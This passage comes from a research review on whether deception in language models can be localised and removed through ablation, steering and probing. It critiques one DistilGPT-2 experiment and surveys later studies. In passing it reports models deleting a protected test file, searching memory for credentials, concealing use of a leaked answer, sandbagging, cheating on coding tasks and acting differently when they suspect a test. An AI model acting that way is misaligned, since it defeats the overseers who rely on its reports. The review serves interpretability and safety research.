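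Kapelko calls the recovery functional regeneration, a term borrowed from neuroscience, and compares the model to a patient who regains a function after a brain injury at some cost to other abilities. In the abstract, Kapelko describes the findings as "consistent with" the view that complex concepts are distributed and entangled. The claim is stronger in the results section, where Kapelko treats the lack of a downward trend as evidence that the representation of deception is redundant and distributed, and that the model uses other pathways when some are removed.

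### Two versions that failed

Before settling on this procedure, Kapelko tried a simpler one, choosing features in the first cycle and blocking the same index numbers in every later cycle. He assumed that a given feature, such as feature 212, would keep its meaning. Perplexity rose as high as 120 after the first round of retraining. Kapelko concluded that even a few epochs of training change a model's internal representations so much that the old dictionary becomes invalid.

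Kapelko does not specify whether each cycle used a newly trained autoencoder. If it did, there is a more mundane explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a feature's index is only its position in an arbitrarily ordered list, so feature 212 in a new dictionary need not be related to feature 212 in the old one. The features themselves also change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Blocking the old indices in a new dictionary would therefore have deleted more or less arbitrary features, even if the model had not changed.

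If the autoencoder stayed the same, the failure is some evidence of how much the model changed, but other evidence is mixed. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) reports that further training dilutes the features of small transformers, which supports Kapelko. But *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that further training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features, so most of a dictionary may survive retraining in a model of that size.

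The other failure Kapelko found was that the score could be misleadingly low after retraining, because the function could move back onto features that the program had already ablated. The remedy was to count the activations of all previously ablated features as zero when calculating the score.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the design. A feature whose decoder weights are zero adds nothing to the layer's output, however active it is, so the model cannot perform a function through it. Perhaps the encoder was registering activity that no longer affected the model. In that case a feature's activity is not evidence of a working function, which also casts doubt on the final score. Or perhaps the earlier ablations were no longer in effect when the program measured the score, and part of the recovery came from deleted components being used again. The remedy also works only if the old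 features can still be identified after retraining, which seems to conflict with the conclusion that retraining had made the old dictionary invalid.

### What the deception score measures

Kapelko describes the score as showing how much more frequently a feature activates on deceptive statements than on truthful ones. The formula is

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \frac{\text{maximum activation of } f \text{ on deceptive statements}}{\text{mean activation of } f \text{ on true statements} + \epsilon},$$

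where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It contains no frequency for the deceptive statements. The numerator depends on a single activation, the highest, while the denominator averages over the whole true set, including all the statements on which the feature is off.

Dividing a maximum by a mean favours rare features. A feature that is active at strength 5 on 1% of the deceptive statements and 1% of the true ones does not distinguish the two sets. But its maximum on the deceptive set is 5 and its mean on the true set is 0.05, so its score is about 100. More generally, a feature that is active at a constant strength on a share $q$ of both sets scores about $1/q$, whatever it responds to. The table compares the feature in this example with two others. It also gives the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, which does not favour rare features.

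| Feature, always at strength 5 when active | Deception score | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 1% of deceptive and 1% of true statements | about 100 | 0 |
| Active on 60% of deceptive and 10% of true statements | about 10 | 2.5 |
| Active on one deceptive statement in 1,000 and on no true ones | 5,000 if $\epsilon$ is 0.001 | 0.005 |

The only useful detector in the table ranks last by deception score. The feature in the bottom row responds to a single statement, perhaps because of an unusual name, and its rank depends only on $\epsilon$.

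Accidents of this kind would be common. Suppose a feature is active on three of the 2,000 statements, for reasons unrelated to truth. There is about a one in eight chance that all three are deceptive, in which case the feature's mean on the true set is zero and it goes to the top of the ranking. A dictionary with 800 such features would contain about 100 that look like perfect deception detectors, twice as many as the 50 places available.

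Rare features also tend to have little effect on the model's output. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that fail to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start mostly respond to surface details of the text, are seldom active, and only weakly affect the model's predictions. A score that rewards rarity will tend to select features like these, so the program may have ablated many features that had little to do with the model's behaviour.

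The formula gives one score per feature, but Kapelko plots a single score for the whole model and does not explain how the feature scores are combined. Under any obvious rule, the drop after each ablation is partly automatic. For example, five features might score 100, 80, 60, 20 and 10. If the program ablates the top three and counts them as zero from then on, the average falls from 54 to 6 and the maximum from 100 to 20, even when the model's text does not change. The sharp falls in the plot are therefore not evidence that ablation reduced deception, even temporarily.

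The recovery is less automatic, because some of the remaining features have to change, but the change could be small. Retraining alters the activations in both layers, and a feature's score rises if it becomes more active on one deceptive statement or less active on the true ones. With a whole dictionary of features, some scores will rise by chance, and the ranking selects those features. The model has also just trained on the deceptive set that the program uses to rank features for the next cycle, so its activations on those statements may have changed for reasons that would not carry over to new ones.

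The score is the experiment's only measure of deception. Kapelko reports no rate of incorrect answers before ablation, after ablation or after retraining. The claim that "deceptive capability" fell and recovered is therefore inferred from activations in two of the model's blocks.

### From recovery to distributed storage

If the score does track deception, though, Kapelko's argument is roughly as follows. Ablating the highest-scoring features removes the behaviour. Retraining restores it while those features are still gone, so other components must now be producing it. The representation of deception must therefore have been redundant and distributed.

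The components that now produce false statements may have learned to do so during retraining. If so, their role is not evidence of where the function was before. Suppose one feature in layer 2 controls all of a model's deception. The program finds and deletes this feature, and the model stops making false statements. Five epochs of training on 1,000 false statements then adjust weights throughout the network to make those statements more probable. The model produces false statements again and the score recovers, even though the original function was perfectly localised.

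Learning 1,000 statements takes little of DistilGPT-2's capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to exploit, and estimated that the models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, DistilGPT-2 could hold about 295 million bits. Even at a generous 200 bits per deceptive statement, all 1,000 would need less than a thousandth of that.

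A network also doesn't need an earlier version of the function to build on. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), two-layer transformers learned a random table that assigned a number to each pair of numbers. Fully trained models memorised 80% of the examples. Because the table followed no rule, the models had to store the answers during training.

However, a model with enough capacity to store a fact may still need to see it many times to learn it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Kapelko's model saw each statement about five times per cycle and 50 times in total, so it may not have memorised them word for word. But picking up the style of GPT-4's false statements, or a general tendency to follow a familiar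 subject with the wrong fact, could be enough to raise the score.

The ablations also covered only part of the model. The program edited the MLP blocks of two layers and left the MLP blocks of the other four intact, along with the attention in all six. Anything that earlier layers had written to the residual stream could also pass the edited blocks unchanged. A deception mechanism confined to attention in the last layer would have survived all ten cycles, despite being localised. Deception could also persist through redundancy. If a model had three separate, localised mechanisms for lying, each sufficient on its own, deleting one would leave the behaviour in place.

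Kapelko suggests that adding the missing control, which ablates random features, would strengthen the evidence, but it would show very little with the present score. Random features mostly have low scores, so ablating them would leave the top of the ranking unchanged and the score high, while ablating the top features would lower it. The two conditions would look completely different even if neither edit changed any answers. The control would be useful only if the experiment also counted false answers on prompts that the model has not trained on.

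A run with retraining but no ablation would be at least as informative. If the score rose just as far in that run, the recoveries would be the ordinary effect of training on false statements. It would also show how much of the rise in perplexity comes from the training alone. Kapelko attributes that rise partly to catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills when it trains on new material, which can happen without ablation.

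Kapelko also stresses that recovery took only a few epochs, but the experiment did not measure how long a model takes to learn the behaviour from scratch, so it can't show whether that is fast.

### Can so small a model deceive?

A model can deceive in the strict sense only if it represents the truth in some form, and DistilGPT-2 may not do so for most facts. Hugging Face quotes a warning from OpenAI, GPT-2's developer, that models like it "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

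The best available numbers are for DistilGPT-2's teacher, the smallest GPT-2. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) turned each of 7,731 facts into a set of competing statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and checked whether a model gave the true one the highest probability. The smallest GPT-2 did so for 13.5% of the facts, compared with 4.7% for random guessing. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) repeated the test with more wordings of each statement and got 12.8% for the same model, compared with about 62% for the best models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DistilGPT-2 has half its teacher's layers and probably does no better. Many of these facts are obscure, and GPT-4's true statements may well have been easier. Still, if a model has no preference for the true answer, giving a false one is a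 mistake rather than deception.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka give a clear example of a false answer without deception. They gave DistilGPT-2 sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time, but DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. DistilGPT-2 was systematically wrong, possibly because it favours whichever name appears more often, although the researchers did not test this. Someone who saw only the outputs might suspect it of choosing the wrong name on purpose. DistilGPT-2 did well at another task, completing the end date of an event with a year later than its start, where it scored 87.3% against GPT-2's 94.0%. Its ability varies by task, so its ability to deceive would need its own test.

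The experiment's definition of deception also requires a model that responds to requests, but DistilGPT-2 only continues text. mlx-community, which distributes a version for Apple computers, warns that the model tends to produce blank space after question-style prompts if it always picks the most likely next token. Training such a model only on false statements may teach it to write more of them, but gives it no practice in answering falsely when a prompt asks for a false answer and truthfully otherwise.

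Larger models do seem to represent truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presents evidence that models develop a linear representation of truth as they grow, with true and false statements on opposite sides of a boundary in activation space. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) tested several models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found the separation weaker in the smaller ones. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters is about 18 times the size of DistilGPT-2.

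Small size does not rule out such a representation, though. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one that formed in a one-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained two invented facts, either both correct or both random, so a model that could detect an error in the first could better predict the second. The model memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 batches of training but began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. When all the training sequences were true, the separation never appeared, presumably because tracking the difference would not have improved the model's predictions. By the same reasoning, DistilGPT-2 would gain little from tracking the difference when retrained on false statements alone.

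If DistilGPT-2 has no representation of deception, Kapelko's result is easy to misread. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) warns that looking inside a model for an ability it lacks yields noise, which a researcher can easily mistake for a distributed or complex property. One of the study's measurements shows how this might happen with truth. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single direction separated true from false statements with a score of 0.938 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on common facts that the model could reproduce. The score fell to 0.792 on a harder collection, where the model could complete only about a third of the facts, so truth appeared more diffuse where the model knew less. Vicidomini therefore recommends confirming that a model can do a task before studying how it represents that task. For Kapelko's experiment, that would mean showing that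 DistilGPT-2 gives true answers to neutral prompts and false ones on request.

### The best case for the distributed reading

Besides the missing control, Kapelko acknowledges that the model is small, the definition of deception is highly specialised, and the statements may have introduced bias. Kapelko presents the work as a test of one idea in one architecture, and parts of the conclusion can still hold despite these limitations.

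If the corrected score counts previously ablated features as zero, it can recover only through features that the program has not yet deleted. At best, the experiment therefore shows that new features in the same two blocks became active on false statements after every round, even after what may have been hundreds of deletions. Those blocks seem to contain no small, fixed set of features through which such activity has to pass. This is a weaker claim than one about how the model originally stored deception, because it concerns only what the model can learn, but it would still count against the prospect of a permanent edit. An earlier study of pruned neurons agrees. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) found that models quickly regained their performance when retrained, so recovery after a deletion is not just a product of Kapelko's score.

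If a developer releases a model's weights, it hardly matters whether retraining restores the behaviour from remnants or creates it anew, because the edit fails either way. Ablation could still be useful if the weights stay private and nobody outside the company can retrain the model. Kapelko's results have little bearing on that case because the experiment never measured false answers between ablation and retraining.

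It is unclear how far these findings carry over to larger models. Kapelko suggests that larger models may have more redundancy and other ways of recovering, which would make deception harder to remove. Vicidomini's measurements hint that it could instead be easier. Within each model family, a single direction captured more of the available information about truth as the models' factual knowledge increased. If deception follows the same pattern, a model with enough knowledge to lie may also represent its lies more compactly than DistilGPT-2 could.

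## Suppressing deception with the weights left unchanged

Kapelko's experiment did not show whether the ablations stopped any deception. Other researchers have tested this directly in models ranging from 4 billion parameters to large commercial systems. They edit activations while the model runs, leave the weights unchanged, and grade what the model writes. Some of these edits stop nearly all of the behaviour they target, while others have almost no effect. Definitions of deception also differ between the studies, and some studies measure harmful behaviour in general.

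### Twelve attention heads

Huan and colleagues studied falsehoods told on request, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with 32 layers. To find where the lie forms, they first looked at the few formatting tokens that separate the user's question from the reply. They converted the activations at these tokens into word predictions, layer by layer, and found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the model had begun its reply. Within roughly the first 15 layers, zeroing the output of the MLP blocks at the same tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time, often made the model answer truthfully. The edit had much less effect when the model was asked for the truth.

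They also blocked attention between particular tokens to see where the information came from. The formatting tokens receive information about the subject of the question (Australia, for example) at around layer 10, and about the word used to request a lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the reply receives the result at around layer 13.

Attention in each layer consists of 32 heads, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens, and the model has 1,024 heads. There are far too many sets of 12 to test them all, so Huan and colleagues searched greedily. They found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head that reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. They used questions on which the model's error probability was below 0.1 when it had no reason to lie and above 0.9 when the prompt told it to. Zeroing 12 heads lowered the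 probability of a false answer under the lying prompt to roughly the level of ordinary error. In one example, with 20 heads zeroed, the model stopped describing Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans and called him the founder of Amazon.

These falsehoods fit the strict definition of deception well, because the model demonstrably has the right answers. The result is also hard to explain as general damage, since a damaged model would rarely produce the correct capital of Australia. This partly makes up for the lack of a control that tests 12 arbitrary heads together. The closest thing to one is a scan of single heads in layers 13 and 15, where most heads made hardly any difference.

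The role of the 12 heads is less clear. The model lies in this test only because the prompt tells it to, and the heads may just carry that instruction to where the answer forms. If so, the model without them would respond as if it had been asked a plain question. Ablating them would stop lies on request, but might not stop lies the model has some other reason to tell. Huan and colleagues give examples of the effect of head ablation in longer conversations, but they measured unrequested lies under a different edit.

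For that edit they used 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth, to find a steering direction. Steering towards honesty in layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers to prompts asking for a lie from 20% to 60%. They then steered a simulated salesperson through three rounds of conversation with a buyer. It became more honest and sold less, but it generally sold more than salespeople made equally honest by prompting alone. A direction derived from requested lies can therefore influence unrequested ones. It is not known whether intervening on the 12 heads would do the same.

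### A secret kept on instruction

Lim and colleagues edited the features of a transcoder, which receives the *input* of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's *output*. If $x$ is the input, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ the true output and $T(x)$ the transcoder's prediction, training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x) \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty on active features}.$$

The prediction $T(x)$ is a sum of a few features, as in a sparse autoencoder, but these features describe what the block computes. Each feature's output feeds into later blocks, so researchers can draw a graph of which features influence which others.

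Lim and colleagues drew such graphs for 100 prompts in which Qwen3-4B has to keep a word secret. They counted the connections among the ten deception features that appeared most often. Two features, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six of the ten, compared with an average of 1.6. Lim and colleagues then subtracted five times each feature's activation, leaving it at minus four times its original strength. This is a form of negative clamping and is much stronger than zeroing. When they suppressed both features, every reply that had withheld the word revealed it.

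For comparison, Lim and colleagues suppressed each of the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features, which flipped 45.8% of the replies on average. The chosen pair is more effective, but other pairs also work. Their fairly high rate is unsurprising, because the controls were themselves deception features. The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.001 suggests. A comparison by rank with 28 control pairs could not justify a p-value below about 0.03, even if the chosen pair outperformed them all.

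Another of their results suggests that part of the effect may be disruption. Pushing the ten features *upwards* should have made the model more secretive. It did so in 21% of the cases where the model had been open, but half of the replies that had withheld the word now revealed it. If pushing the same features in either direction can make the model reveal the word, the model may simply be losing track of the instruction.

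This task makes it especially likely that an edit will lead the model to reveal the secret word without making it more honest. The user asks for a word in the model's prompt, and the obvious response is to provide it. To withhold the word, the model has to detect that it should stay hidden, and an edit to a confidentiality feature can prevent that. The experiment is therefore closer to a study of confidentiality than of lying. A more informative test would have the model deny that a secret word exists, then check whether the edit removes the denial while leaving the model able to decline politely.

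### Lies that labelled features did not stop

The party game used by DeLeeuw and colleagues comes closer to a lie with a motive. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly" to win, and the rules forbid lying but let the winner pardon it. No instruction tells the model to lie about its team. This still falls short of spontaneous deception, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, because the prompt puts winning above everything else.

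They edited Llama 3.3 70B using a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The dashboard can set a feature anywhere from −1 (complete suppression) to +1. When they adjusted the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied about its team at both extremes. With "Deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1. Suppressing the other deception features did not stop it from lying either.

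The same tool did suppress talk of bananas, so the edits were affecting the model's output. But a topic is easier to suppress than a lie, because it shows up in a small set of words and an edit can remove it by making those words less likely. To stop the lie, an edit has to make the model name a different team and give up its best chance of winning. A behaviour such as flattery would have been a fairer comparison.

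One explanation for the failure is that the labels did not accurately describe what the features did, and the experiments provide some evidence for this. When DeLeeuw and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", the model made guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Nobody searching the labels for deception would have picked that feature. Only one feature could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth, and its label, "People falling for deception or trickery", describes the victims of deception.

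The other explanation is that the dictionary has no feature for this kind of lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a possible example of such a gap. During training, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. A separate tool that translates activations into sentences produced text about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no sparse-autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned one. The translation tool sometimes invents details, though, so the example is suggestive at best.

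Redundancy could also cause this failure. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lie, but the text became much less coherent. The lie may have stopped because all three features contributed to it, or because the model could no longer play the game.

Bad labels have the most direct support of these explanations, because features with unpromising labels did change the behaviour. Missing features and redundancy remain possible, since the experiment tested only about 100 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 features, with few trials for each. A better test would use attribution to estimate how much every feature contributes to the lie itself, then suppress the top candidates together. If that also failed, bad labels could not explain the failure.

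### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided the problem of labels by choosing features for their effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code or bad advice. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model can do all of this without saying anything it represents as false, so their results are only indirect evidence about deception.

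They took the 1,000 features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most after the harmful training, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one, which they named the "toxic persona", is typically active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the harmful models' activations suppressed them. For each feature, they used the strongest edit that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same limit in its steering tests on two Gemma models.

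Wang and colleagues then measured several kinds of bad behaviour separately. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. An edit that makes a model less malicious may therefore not reduce its false statements.

They also trained a model in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. It became more deceptive but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, and the toxic persona feature was more active than before. This hints at a link between the feature and deception, but it is only a correlation without a steering test on the deceptive answers.

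Strengthening a feature can also suppress misalignment. OpenAI found a feature, active at the start of every assistant reply, whose activity fell more than any other's after training on bad advice. Turning it back up reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the harmful models tested. Every other feature that reduced misalignment in this way made the answers less coherent. Many of these protective features did little to make the original model misaligned when turned down, so a feature can evidently stop a behaviour without being what normally prevents it.

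Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the provocative feature by attribution. Steering a well-behaved model towards it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation of a user's beliefs by 40%. Many of the features chosen by attribution had effects well outside the range of the random features used as a baseline. Validating a belief is closer to deception than giving violent advice is, but it counts as lying only if the model represents the belief as false, which the test did not measure.

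### Features with other names

Anthropic tried suppressing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview's awareness that it might be in a test, which a developer might not consider deception. Its researchers built three directions from contrasting prompts. The first concerned whether an agent recognises a test, the second whether someone is monitoring its output, and the third whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. As controls, they used directions from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

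Suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it behave somewhat worse. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Unprompted deception of users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Even a small change in deception matters for interpreting other ablation studies, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an edit that happens to increase this suspicion will lower its measured deception without making it more honest in ordinary use.

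In another experiment, Anthropic steered a sparse-autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code". An early version of the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials it did not have. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model stopped considering the search and worked on the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also made the search less common, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. With some other features and behaviours, a moderate increase encouraged the bad action and a larger one suppressed it.

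Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. Searching for credentials is not deception, but Anthropic noticed the same pattern while studying features that accompany deceptive actions. If a feature for deception also represents that deception is bad, ablating it could remove part of what makes the model object to lying. A researcher who tested only prompts on which the model already lies would miss this effect.

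Anthropic reports no suppression experiment for the clearest case of deception in the document. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task anyway. It submitted the leaked number and deliberately widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. Without results from suppressing these features, it is unclear whether they caused the cover-up or only represented it.

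### What a successful suppression shows

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) has some of the best controls. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice until 21.4% of its answers to eight unrelated questions were coherent but misaligned. They found a single direction by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, then projected that direction out while the model ran. The test follows the same logic as ablating a sparse-autoencoder feature, although this direction does not come from a sparse autoencoder. The table compares the effects of removing different directions, with 800 answers per condition.

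| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, in the most effective group of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own, in every layer | 3.1%, with less coherent text |
| A random direction | about 22% |
| A direction from models trained on insecure code | no reduction |

The drop from 21.4% to 9.8% is far too large to be chance with samples of this size, and the text stayed about as coherent as under random ablation, so the model's misalignment did depend on that direction. But nearly half of the misaligned answers remained, so the misalignment must also depend on something else. Drake and Eberstadt also estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions they used for testing, which may exaggerate the effect.

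They therefore built a second direction from separate material, using the model as it was before the harmful training. Adding this direction produced misaligned answers in all three models they tried, and raised the rate of such answers to 11.5% in the ordinary chat model. Removing it from the harmfully trained model did not help. The rate was 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they removed that model's own direction in the same run. The comparison is imperfect, because the second direction worked best in the last layer and removing it everywhere made the output unusable. Still, it shows why a direction that produces a behaviour when added must also be removed to test whether the model needs it for that behaviour.

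By the second standard, Huan and colleagues have the best evidence on lying. They found that just over 1% of the attention heads were necessary for lies on request, which is close to what the localisation hypothesis predicts. But a bottleneck is also most likely for this kind of lie, because the request enters through a word or two of the prompt and everything that depends on it has to pass through the heads that read those words. A lie in the party game depends on the model's role, the other players' questions and the goal of winning, so there may be no comparable bottleneck to ablate.

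A successful suppression therefore identifies a place in the model where an edit reliably changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. Edits elsewhere may also change it, as the control pairs in Qwen3-4B and the assistant feature in GPT-4o suggest, and the model may still be able to produce the behaviour in a way those prompts did not elicit. Drake and Eberstadt also steered Qwen2.5-32B away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment afterwards rose from about 19% to about 28%, and in a 7-billion-parameter version from about 24% to about 50%. Random directions caused no such increase. Steering while the weights could still change seems to have led the model to learn another way of producing the misaligned behaviour.

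## How widely deception is spread through a model

Huan and colleagues stopped a model from lying when asked to lie by removing 12 attention heads, which suggests that at least one kind of deception depends on a small part of the model. A model can carry information in many places and use it in only a few. This makes it easy to misread studies that measure activations without editing them, which often seem to show that deception is widely spread. These studies count the directions or features that distinguish deceptive text from honest text, and some of the counts approach a hundred.

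### Counting directions by removing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To probe for deception, they collect activations $h$ from honest and deceptive responses and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The probe depends only on the component of $h$ along $w$ and ignores everything at right angles to it.

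A single probe can't show how many such directions there are. In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds them one after another:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. This gives a direction $w$.
2. Project that direction out of every activation, so that the classifier gives the same answer for every input.
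3. Train a new classifier on what remains, project out its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

When the label has two values, each round removes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and they concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy.

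In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied INLP to deception in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two DeepSeek versions trained for reasoning. The models wrote persuasive arguments for either the right or the wrong answer to exam questions, and an argument for the wrong answer counted as deceptive. Probes did no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy in models of 7 billion or more and over 90% in the larger reasoning model. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers. INLP needed about 20 rounds to reduce the probes' accuracy to chance in Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

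Taken at face value, this suggests that ablation would be difficult, since an editor might have to remove a hundred directions, and more in larger models. But the experiment defines deception loosely. The prompt asks for a convincing argument and doesn't tell the model which answer is correct, so a model that doesn't know the answer will argue for both options in much the same way. That could explain why the probes perform at chance at 1.5 billion parameters, in which case the result isn't evidence about how such a model represents a lie. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

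### Why the count can mislead

The number of rounds depends heavily on how the researchers choose each direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess on the usual training losses if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are enough uses the fact that, for a linear classifier with a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same vector for every example and can only make a constant guess.

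The average activations of two classes differ along only one direction, so removing that direction is enough to eliminate the difference. Suppose the averages on deceptive and honest text differ by $(2, 1)$, and the second coordinate is so noisy that a classifier relies almost entirely on the first. INLP then projects out a direction close to $(1, 0)$, which leaves a difference of about $(0, 1)$ for the next classifier to find. Projecting out $(2, 1)$ would have removed the whole difference in one round. With thousands of dimensions, INLP can keep finding remaining parts of the difference for many rounds.

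Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, confirmed this on word vectors. One projection along the difference between the averages achieved what took INLP 10 to 15. They also reproduced several of INLP's other effects on the vectors by adding random projections, which suggests that the later rounds partly amount to random damage. In a test with 18 parts of speech, *LEACE* reports that INLP removed 360 dimensions from the language model BERT and still left some of the information behind, while the new method needed to remove 17.

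The hundred directions in Qwen 14B might therefore shrink to one under a different method, but neither number measures how widely the concept is spread through the model. Finding one direction would not show that deception occupies only one. After the single projection, a nonlinear classifier could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score may still rank examples from the two classes correctly even when the class averages are equal.

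Some of the directions may also reflect the test material more than deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The full probe scored 0.71 on false reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). When they restricted the probe to about 15 well-chosen directions, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.83. The directions that mattered most to a probe trained on role-play transferred no better than the full set.

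Yoo and Skapars found these subsets using labelled examples from the new datasets, so the result shows that a small shared subspace exists but doesn't show that a developer could easily find it. They also didn't test whether removing the subspace would change the model's behaviour.

### Directions the model does not use

Like a feature, a direction can correlate with deception without affecting what the model writes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this for grammatical properties by removing each one and measuring the change in the model's predictions. High probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property. *LEACE* found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although probes detect this information best in earlier layers.

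Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested deception in Gemma-2-9B by telling it to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. They took a direction that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each feature aligned with this direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

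Projecting out the whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12.1%. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction changed 6.8%, and ablating 16 random features changed 0.7%. The direction's influence is therefore fairly concentrated in a small number of features, and a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features those are.

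Ablating the 16 shared features did not make the model honest. In a test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy under the lying prompt fell from 40% to 33%. These features seem to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not that answer is a lie, so a small set of features can change the results of a deception test without controlling deception.

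Two other results show the same gap between detecting deception and controlling it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a direction that tracks whether a model is reading a deceptive response, but it was no more informative than random directions when the models were writing deceptive responses. In *Rift* (2026), a direction separated lies from honest answers well, but adding it to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B produced incoherent text, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". The first check had counted eight successes out of eight because it tested only whether the correct word was absent.

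### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied both the detection and control of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts stated a fact before asking about it, so the model always had access to the truth. The prompt told the model to deceive in the instructed setting and only supplied a motive in the spontaneous one. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. Luikham counted both fabrication and omission as deception, although only fabrication fits the strict definition.

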